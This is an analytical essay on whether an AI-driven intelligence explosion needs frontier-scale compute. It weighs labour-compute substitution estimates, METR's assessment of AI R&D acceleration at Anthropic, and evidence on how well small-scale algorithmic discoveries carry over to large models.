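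In one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks, changing how they calculated the price of compute lowered the estimate based on raw compute from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, but 0.89 is below 1, the dividing line in their model. With equal weights, it implies a ceiling of about 300 times the present pace for the lab and about 3 times for a group with 1% of the compute. The lab's ceiling drops to 14 times the present pace if the estimate is one standard error lower, and practically disappears if it is one standard error higher.

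Later theoretical work has not filled the gap. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves it out of its model.

### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Researchers at Epoch AI had based the pessimistic case on an estimate from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. If σ were similar in AI research, the lab's ceiling would be about 6. The Epoch AI researchers expected a software-only acceleration to die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

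Davidson replies that such estimates are weak evidence about AI. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of many thousands. No one has tested the CES formula over anything like that range. Chan and colleagues raise a related worry about economists' models of growth, which have a track record only at growth rates of a few per cent a year.

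Studies covering longer periods also tend to find easier substitution. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms with a sudden influx of workers are short of machines at first, but later find production methods that suit their mix of inputs. A factory might take decades to do this. Davidson thinks that fast automated researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, after which ρ might look close to 0. This assumes that the researchers can find better ways to work mostly by thinking. If they had to test each one on real training runs, the shortage of compute would slow the reorganisation too.

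Davidson also points out that economists measure the effect of adding workers to a firm, while an intelligence explosion would also make the workers smarter and faster. He cites a then-unpublished survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland, in which the median speed-up was sixfold if every researcher were as good as the company's best. They later published a figure of 3.25 for research taste alone. Even this lower figure is more than half of the manufacturing ceiling of 6, and it comes entirely from differences between people who already work at AI companies.

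Davidson's own view of ρ depends mostly on how much he thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress. He finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible, because these researchers could make experiments smaller and shorter, optimise every piece of code and think of better ideas to test. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. He also finds a ceiling below thirtyfold somewhat implausible, so he concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. But this is a judgement about research that nobody has seen, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

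The argument he ranks highest is that AI can improve by several routes, and a shortage of compute would have to block all of them to stop progress. For example, scaffolding might improve, or a model might generate useful training data for its successor. The CES formula treats research as limited by its weakest part, but a lab needs only one of these routes to work. A group with few chips also needs only one, and it has more reason to look for routes that need little compute.

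Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that AI developers will at some point increase effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He argues that bottlenecks would matter little early on, because the curves for ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 stay close until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Yet with a thousand times the labour, they already differ about threefold, since ρ = 0 gives 32 times the present pace and ρ = −0.2 gives 10. Ten times the present pace would still be extraordinary, but a threefold difference could determine whether a rival has time to catch up.

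### Counting experiments instead of chips

Researchers need experiments, and compute is only the means of running them. Davidson argues that a lab whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Research labor and experiments then both grow on the same chips, so the limit on research progress rises as the software improves.

Sceptics can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. As in Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms do not let a lab run more of these, because they make the frontier model and the experiment more powerful in the same proportion. The lab could get around this by keeping its best model at a fixed capability for a while and using the efficiency gains to run each experiment with less compute. It would give up some immediate progress for faster research.

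The history of AI also reads differently depending on which input one counts. The CES formula is symmetric, so if extra labour soon stops helping a lab with fixed compute, extra compute must soon stop helping a lab with fixed labour. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude, and the number of people working at the frontier by only three or four. If raw compute and labour were strong complements, labour would have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on ever-cheaper chips, but they have spent a growing share.

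The number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run has changed much less, because training runs grew along with compute. The past decade is therefore compatible with strong complementarity between labour and large experiments. It doesn't prove it, though, because the number of large experiments barely changed, so we can't learn much about what happens when they run short.

Davidson thinks the history still counts against the sceptics. He says the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. But companies keep many of their results to themselves, so the relevant number may be how many experiments each company can run. A lab that spends a hundred times more on each model can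 also spend a hundred times more on experiments, and so test as many ideas as before at a thousandth of full size.

Better labour also seems unlikely to stop helping at exactly today's level. A company with OpenAI's chips would surely make much slower progress if its researchers all thought ten times more slowly than OpenAI's and its best researcher were only as good as OpenAI's median. If replacing those researchers with OpenAI's would make a large difference, replacing OpenAI's with much faster and better ones probably would too.

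Someone who thinks compute is a bottleneck can reply that the slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, while researchers at real labs constantly ask for more compute, so real labs may be near the point where compute starts to limit them. This is a fair reply, but it only works if extra chips would be nearly useless to the slow company. The company could at least use them to run all its experiments at full size or have a program search through thousands of designs.

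How many informative experiments an outside group can run depends a lot on whether they have to be near the leading lab's frontier or only the group's own. Suppose the lab spends a tenth of its yearly R&D compute on one big training run, and an experiment is informative if it uses at least 1% as much compute as that run. The lab can then run 900 such experiments a year. A group with 1% of the lab's compute can run 10, and only if it trains no model of its own. If the lab's training run grows tenfold while the group's compute stays the same, the group has enough compute for only one.

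But a group improving models a hundredth the size could run 900 experiments near its own frontier. It would be short of experiments only if its findings at that size failed to carry over to larger models. Davidson argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that this problem would probably slow a software intelligence explosion only slightly. Still, a lab that tests its methods at full size has an advantage over a group that never can.

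Some experiments also have to run one after another, because the result of one determines the design of the next. If each takes a week, a million researchers will still wait a week for each result. This bottleneck limits a frontier lab about as much as a smaller rival, except where extra chips can make a single run finish sooner.

### The range in which the labs pull away

If σ is 1 or more, a lack of compute doesn't permanently exclude any group, since even one with 1% of the chips can reach any given pace of progress with enough labour.

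At the opposite extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, partly because this is plausible and partly because it simplifies the model. Under this assumption, adding researchers doesn't speed up progress. Any lab with a fixed stock of chips, including a frontier lab, makes slower progress as ideas get harder to find.

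Recent evidence makes this extreme less likely. Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and METR guesses that AI was the main cause. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that training compute did not grow any faster over the same period, so extra research labour must speed up progress at least somewhat. He adds that this doesn't test the milder view he finds more plausible, in which compute caps progress at several times today's pace. The evidence against the extreme view may not be very strong, since *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes more than half of the speed-up to causes other than AI.

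Between the extremes, the CES formula implies that the lab and the outsider differ more in speed than in whether they accelerate. At ρ = −0.2, once a lab has a thousand times today's labour for each unit of compute, 1% more labour adds only 0.2% to its pace. Progress would then keep accelerating only if each doubling of total research effort produced more than five doublings of efficiency. Forethought's best guess, before allowing for fixed hardware, was between 1 and 4 doublings.

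Unless experiments also needed less compute, the lab would make one large jump in speed and then gradually slow down. A group with 1% of the lab's chips and 1% of its automated researchers has as many researchers per chip, so it would stop accelerating at the same point. A group that used extra researchers to try to make up for having fewer chips would reach that point earlier.

The argument for the frontier labs is therefore strongest as a claim about who can go very fast. Suppose that an explosion matters if it reaches ten times the lab's present pace, and that an outsider can't compete if even unlimited researchers wouldn't bring it to the lab's present pace. With equal weights, the lab can reach ten times its present pace if ρ is above about −0.30, and a group with 1% of the compute can't compete if ρ is below about −0.15. Both conditions hold when σ is between 0.77 and 0.87.

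This range is narrow, and Davidson's preferred values of ρ, from −0.2 to 0, overlap with only part of it. The range is even narrower for a rival with more compute. If the rival has a twentieth of the lab's compute, which is roughly the ratio of Z.ai's R&D budget to OpenAI's, ρ has to be between −0.30 and −0.23. If the rival has a tenth, there is no such range, because any ρ that lets the lab go ten times faster also lets the rival go as fast as the lab does now.

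## What measurements from inside the labs show

Estimates of how easily research labour replaces experiment compute are poor, mainly because AI companies rarely publish how much of either they use. More information came out in the autumn of 2026, most of it about Anthropic. Research there was speeding up, but the company's spending on chips was also growing very fast, so it is hard to tell how much of the speedup came from the additional chips.

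### How labs divide their compute

Denain and Wu found that MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs, as did OpenAI, whose budget was more than twenty times as large. The two small developers probably scaled down their experiments to suit the models they could train, which fits the idea that a small group can run many experiments near its own frontier. This doesn't show whether those experiments were as useful as OpenAI's.

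The absolute amounts are much further apart. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year.

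In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish information about how it allocates this compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI R&D the AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own numbers, which the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had intended to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway through METR's visit. METR's public report also doesn't give how fast experiment compute grew during the year in which research sped up, which would be the most useful number for judging where an explosion could happen.

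### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually deep access to a frontier lab. METR kept the equivalent of two or three full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the assessment and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

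METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

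Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, and a model can improve quickly at tasks with clear answers without improving as much at messier work.

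Observers without access to unreleased models would have seen less of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in pace. Adding Anthropic's newer internal models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

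METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. People were still doing essential parts of the work, since AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. However, researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

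The reasons for the 80% figure are mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose the redactions. Readers can see the benchmark trend, but they have to rely much more on METR's judgement for the attribution to AI.

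Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR also judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

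These numbers surprised even forecasters who had expected the loop to matter soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculate that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, which is five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The earlier estimate that AI had sped up overall progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold looks out of date, at least for Anthropic.

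### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. If each used to supply half of the progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to become three times as fast for total progress to double. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

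Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas model, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the figure to around 10, equivalent to everyone at Anthropic having ten working days for each day that passes outside.

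Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Simple counts of output are also unreliable. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment, run outside the company, that doesn't rely on self-reports. Researchers randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task, and it compared two models, so it can't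 confirm a tenfold gain over working without AI. It does show a better model making people substantially faster at a piece of AI engineering that a small company might also need to do, and such a company can get that help if it has access to the model.

### What METR found about bottlenecks

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious obstacle, including experiment compute, that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This finding counts against the view that extra research labour is already nearly useless at the labs.

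But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and it applies to a company whose compute spending has been quadrupling every year. Such a company might foresee no shortage because it expects to get more chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest, quotes one Anthropic researcher who told METR that coding was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were. If those are the remaining limits, a group with the same AI and a fixed set of chips could run short of compute well before Anthropic does.

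Davidson breaks the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour. He raises his estimate of the second only somewhat, since a shortage of compute could still limit research effort later. He raises his estimate of the third only slightly, because some recent progress came from areas where gains were unusually easy, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score). He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but far from inevitable.

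The evidence has strengthened most for the first link, which is also the one an outsider could most easily copy, by obtaining the model. Compute-rich labs therefore have the least protection there, although they do get the newest models first.

### How much of the credit belongs to compute

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Tadepalli bases his objection on the fact that this leaves out the compute used for experiments.

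He starts from Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes every researcher K times as productive. The lab now has more ideas to test, so an extra chip is worth more to it. If the price of chips hasn't changed, the lab should keep adding them until the value of an extra chip falls back to its original level. In this formula, that happens when R&D compute has also grown K-fold. Software progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

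On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from more productive labour and 45% from the added compute. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. This attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, and leaves the other 20% unexplained.

Tadepalli infers his figure from what a well-run company would do, not from a record of what Anthropic did. He considers several ways it could be wrong, which Barlark summarises. Extra chips may cost more and more, because the lab has to outbid others for them or take them from paying customers. AI's share would then be higher, but it would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5 times with each doubling of R&D compute. Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips. This would explain an 80% share only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment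 after a full year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a frontier lab gave so little attention to its compute.

He also considers whether labour might matter far more than Greenblatt's exponents imply. Under this formula, a company that spends efficiently divides its budget between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. AI companies spend more on R&D compute than on staff, which suggests that labour's exponent is, if anything, below 0.55.

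The strongest reply is that making software progress 2.5 times as fast in Tadepalli's way would have required 2.5 times as much R&D compute as Anthropic's earlier growth would have given it. If Anthropic divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2025, it could not have freed enough for this even by turning away every customer, so its total compute would also have had to grow faster than before. The fourfold yearly growth in its spending is an average over about three years, so it doesn't show whether total compute growth sped up.

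The staff's estimate of a twelvefold gain also fits badly with full scaling. If researchers became 12 times as productive and the lab added 12 times the compute, software progress should also have become about 12 times as fast, but METR's result implies something nearer 2 or 3 times. Either the staff are overestimating, or Anthropic added much less compute than Tadepalli's rule recommends, or new ideas have become much harder to find. With no added compute, the same formula predicts that a twelvefold gain in labour would make software progress about four times as fast, which is much closer to METR's result.

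Some of the dispute is about how much of the progress to credit to AI and how much to added chips. METR may have credited AI with the effect of any added chips because the lab could use them well only after AI had made its researchers so productive. Tadepalli thinks this is possible, and it would make the two accounts compatible. How the credit is divided could still matter for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the plausible cause must be AI automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, but someone who accepted Tadepalli's division of the credit could disagree.

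On Tadepalli's account, an outsider that can't get more chips speeds up with each improvement in AI but falls further behind a frontier lab that can. For example, the same AI might make researchers at a lab and at a smaller group 2.5 times as productive. If the lab also increases its compute 2.5 times and the group can't add any, the lab's software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast and the group's about 1.7 times, so the lab's speed advantage grows by half. If productivity and the lab's compute both rose tenfold, that advantage would nearly triple.

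### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period that METR studied, so a doubling in pace doesn't show that the loop could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for that from three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Their condition is

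e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Here e₁ measures how much a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement without help from better AI. It is low when ideas quickly get harder to find. The term e₂ measures the effect of AI capability on the rate of improvement, and e₃ measures the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. Multiplying e₂ by e₃ gives the strength of the loop that runs through the AI.

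The threshold is 1 because acceleration here means that the percentage growth rate rises. Once algorithms are twice as efficient, the same percentage gain requires twice as large an absolute improvement. If e₁ is 0.5, e₂ is 0.8 and e₃ is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and e₂ rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, e₁ alone is well below 1.

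A shortage of experiment compute can lower e₂. As AI improves, each further gain in its ability may add less to research because the chips are already in use. A shortage of human judgement, or of chips to run the AI, can have the same effect. The sum can therefore be above 1 for a while and then drop below it, producing a temporary growth spurt. If labour and compute are strong complements, a group with few chips for the amount of AI labour it uses would have a lower e₂ than a frontier lab with the same model, and might never have a growth spurt.

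Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition by measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that each extra point has to raise AI R&D productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% would compound to make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times for gains of 15%.

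They describe the calculation as rough. It relies partly on engineers' own reports, and engineering is only one part of research. It also averages over a period when the return was rising, and they published it in September, before METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues infer from that assessment that each point of capability has recently been adding more to research than earlier points did. The current return could therefore be well above 9% and may have reached 15%, but neither group has measured it directly. The condition also concerns only the abilities that AI research needs, so a benchmark gain that did little for the wider economy could still contribute to the loop.

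### The missing comparison group

METR documented a partial version of the loop at Anthropic, which has a great deal of compute, and nobody has done a comparable study of a developer with little. Anthropic also differs from a startup in its staff, unreleased models and accumulated know-how, so a study of Anthropic alone can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of the others.

The 1.4 figure for all developers is not a substitute, because it combines Anthropic's models with those of other companies, including other frontier labs. METR's explanations for the difference also concern how well the benchmarks measure each company's models. Even a clear finding that other developers had sped up less would be ambiguous, since they might have had weaker AI, fewer chips or less experience using AI in research.

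Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests that know-how is part of its advantage. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." If rivals lacked only chips, publishing the information would do Anthropic little harm. The rivals it had in mind may well be OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips, so this is only weak evidence that a small group could use the same methods.

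Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that AI companies would get further than the public even with identical models, because the companies run them with roughly 10,000 times as much compute. That figure is a loose comparison with ordinary users, and a well-funded startup would be at a much smaller disadvantage.

The findings support the claim that an explosion would start first in a frontier lab, because a leading company has already sped up and its newest internal models are part of the evidence for that acceleration. The findings give little support to the stronger claim that an explosion could start only there. That claim would need evidence that similar AI had barely changed the pace of developers with much less compute.

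A direct test would be to give several developers of different sizes the same new model, track their software progress before and after, and record how many chips each one added. Until someone does that, a rough check is how many months smaller developers trail the leaders. If the leaders double their pace and a small developer stays the same number of months behind, the small developer must have roughly doubled its pace too, though it might have done so either through its own research or by copying the leaders.

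## Whether discoveries from small experiments hold at large scale

A group with few chips can still run many experiments on small models. But these experiments will help it build a frontier model only if the discoveries also work on large models.

To use a new idea, a developer has to find it, confirm that it works at the intended size, and train a model good enough to benefit from it. These stages can need very different amounts of compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that part of a language model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was hardly a concern, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important once models had grown much larger. The idea took little compute to find, but only developers with large models had much to gain from it.

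### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which innovations had reduced the compute needed to train language models. Earlier statistical work had put the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. An innovation is scale-invariant if this gain is the same for every size of training run, and scale-dependent if it changes with size, for example from 2 in a small run to 50 in a large one.

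They began with ablations on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. In an ablation, researchers replace one part of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs. Most of the changes they tested cut compute by less than a factor of 2, and the gains overlapped. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Including published estimates for innovations they didn't test, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

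To look for the rest, they trained three kinds of model at many sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters: a modern Transformer, a Transformer without four improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM. The two Transformers improved at nearly the same rate as compute increased, so the four improvements helped about equally at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the amount of compute typically used to train a notable model in 2023 and estimated that the switch from LSTMs reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

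Gundlach and colleagues found one other scale-dependent gain, which they calculate was a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. It came from the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data, which replaced an earlier rule by Kaplan and colleagues. All the innovations together gave an estimated gain of a factor of 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

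Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as a yearly efficiency gain of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale, although Gundlach and colleagues' revised figures imply about 2.1-fold for the larger models. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 8-fold at the 1.5 rate and about 41-fold at the 2.1 rate. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones.

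The size of this advantage depends on how much smaller the outsider is. By the same fitted curves, a developer with 1% of a lab's training compute would get a little over a quarter of the lab's gain from switching to the Transformer, or nearly 100-fold if the lab's gain were 352-fold. The historical rates are a poor guide to how fast labs or outsiders would progress from now on, because everyone has already made the switch. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measured rate depends on the starting point. In a series of ever larger modern models, efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

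The extrapolation is also very long. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, while an earlier version of the study projected the results to 10^23. If the difference in slope between the Transformer and the LSTM were a quarter larger, the estimated total of 3,360 would rise to roughly 36,000, and if it were a quarter smaller, the total would fall to roughly 500. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the progress.

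Other evidence on scale-dependence is mixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 estimate, fitted statistical models to the historical record and found little sign that new methods had changed how steeply performance improves with scale. But larger models also tended to be newer, so it's hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues may even have understated scale-dependence. They credited mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, with a constant gain of 2. One later study estimated a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations, another estimated 20 at 10^20, and both found that the gain grows with compute.

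### How much compute past discoveries took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute it takes to find ideas, rather than the benefit from using them. It catalogs 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the capacity of the hardware.

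Training the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at full speed could do this in about 11 hours. So the innovation with the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' study took little compute to develop by today's standards, even though most of the benefit went to developers who later trained much larger models.

This makes it hard to accept part of Josephson's argument. His team tested several well-known techniques on a model with 165 million parameters, and three that work at any size together improved efficiency 3.5-fold. From published estimates, Josephson puts the gain from the Transformer at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. He attributes perhaps 99% of the historical improvement to advances that depend on large amounts of compute, and concludes that developers needed that much compute both to develop and to validate them. But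 the Transformer, his main example, didn't take large amounts of compute to develop, although it did need them to reach its full value.

Barnett also asked how many of the 36 innovations could have been developed under strict limits on compute. About half used no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine required almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. The developers of ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. By the same reasoning, a shortage of chips would not prevent a small group from finding many useful ideas.

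These figures probably understate how much compute the research took. They leave out failed experiments, unpublished preliminary work, and later tests by others to confirm that an idea worked on larger models. They also give a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer, and don't cover innovations that closed labs kept secret or improvements made after pretraining. On the other hand, the researchers may have used more compute than they needed, since they would have economised if they had had fewer chips.

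For innovations that required significant computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that if this continues, the typical new innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 operations and a thousand H100s. A thousand H100s would be beyond a hobbyist and most universities, but a well-funded startup could rent that many. It is less than a tenth of a percent of the chips Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Some of the growth may reflect researchers using larger clusters because they have them.

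### The NanoGPT speedrun

Since May 2024, contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model starts as a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and must reach a fixed accuracy at predicting text. Everyone uses eight H100s, so the gains come from software. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold improvement.

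METR (2026) used an AI model to help classify every record by how original it was and where the idea came from. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adaptations of existing work sped it up by another factor of 3, and new inventions by a further factor of 1.6. Contributors were mostly catching up with published research in the first 20 records, only one of which was an invention. About a third of the later records were inventions.

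The contest therefore makes the pace of discovery look faster than it was. Two analyses that start from the original GPT-2 in 2019 found that the number of operations needed to match it fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, close to the small-scale rate in Cunningham and colleagues' summary. The 700-fold improvement since GPT-2 measures training time on fixed hardware, so it also includes gains from making the same chips run faster.

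Finding these ideas took very little compute. METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing in total. They said contributors commonly work on a single chip and use all eight only for final tests. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is partly because the target model is so small that a full-size test takes less than two minutes. The same researchers might well run short of compute if each full-size test took a month on a large cluster.

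METR also estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, and that this barely changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR doubts that the amount of work would stay flat over a wider range. Still, for a while at least, people found new improvements on fixed hardware without needing more work for each one, which is what a small group would need.

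Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR considered none of these contributions deep, but they looked much like the human ones from the same period. One agent found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months.

In July 2026 METR tested agents on the contest directly, using a measure it calls the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR assumed that people charge $150 an hour, so a 1% improvement costs about $2,500. It then ran six AI models on the March record for up to five days, with a budget of up to $10,000 each to cover both the models and the chips.

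GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, equivalent to one or two human contributions. The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% improvement cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400.

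The agents also used far more compute than the human contributors. METR gave each agent continuous access to 32 H100s, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would reduce the cost but would probably not bring much larger improvements. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results are a poor guide to how much agents could achieve now. They are more informative about the kind of improvement the agents found. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas from the two best models were good enough to accept, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

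### What carries over to large models

The clearest success from the speedrun is Muon, a new optimizer (the rule a training program uses to adjust a model's parameters). A contributor introduced it in the third record, and two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, later used it to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Their choice is good evidence that Muon helps at that size, but it doesn't show how much compute Muon saves there.

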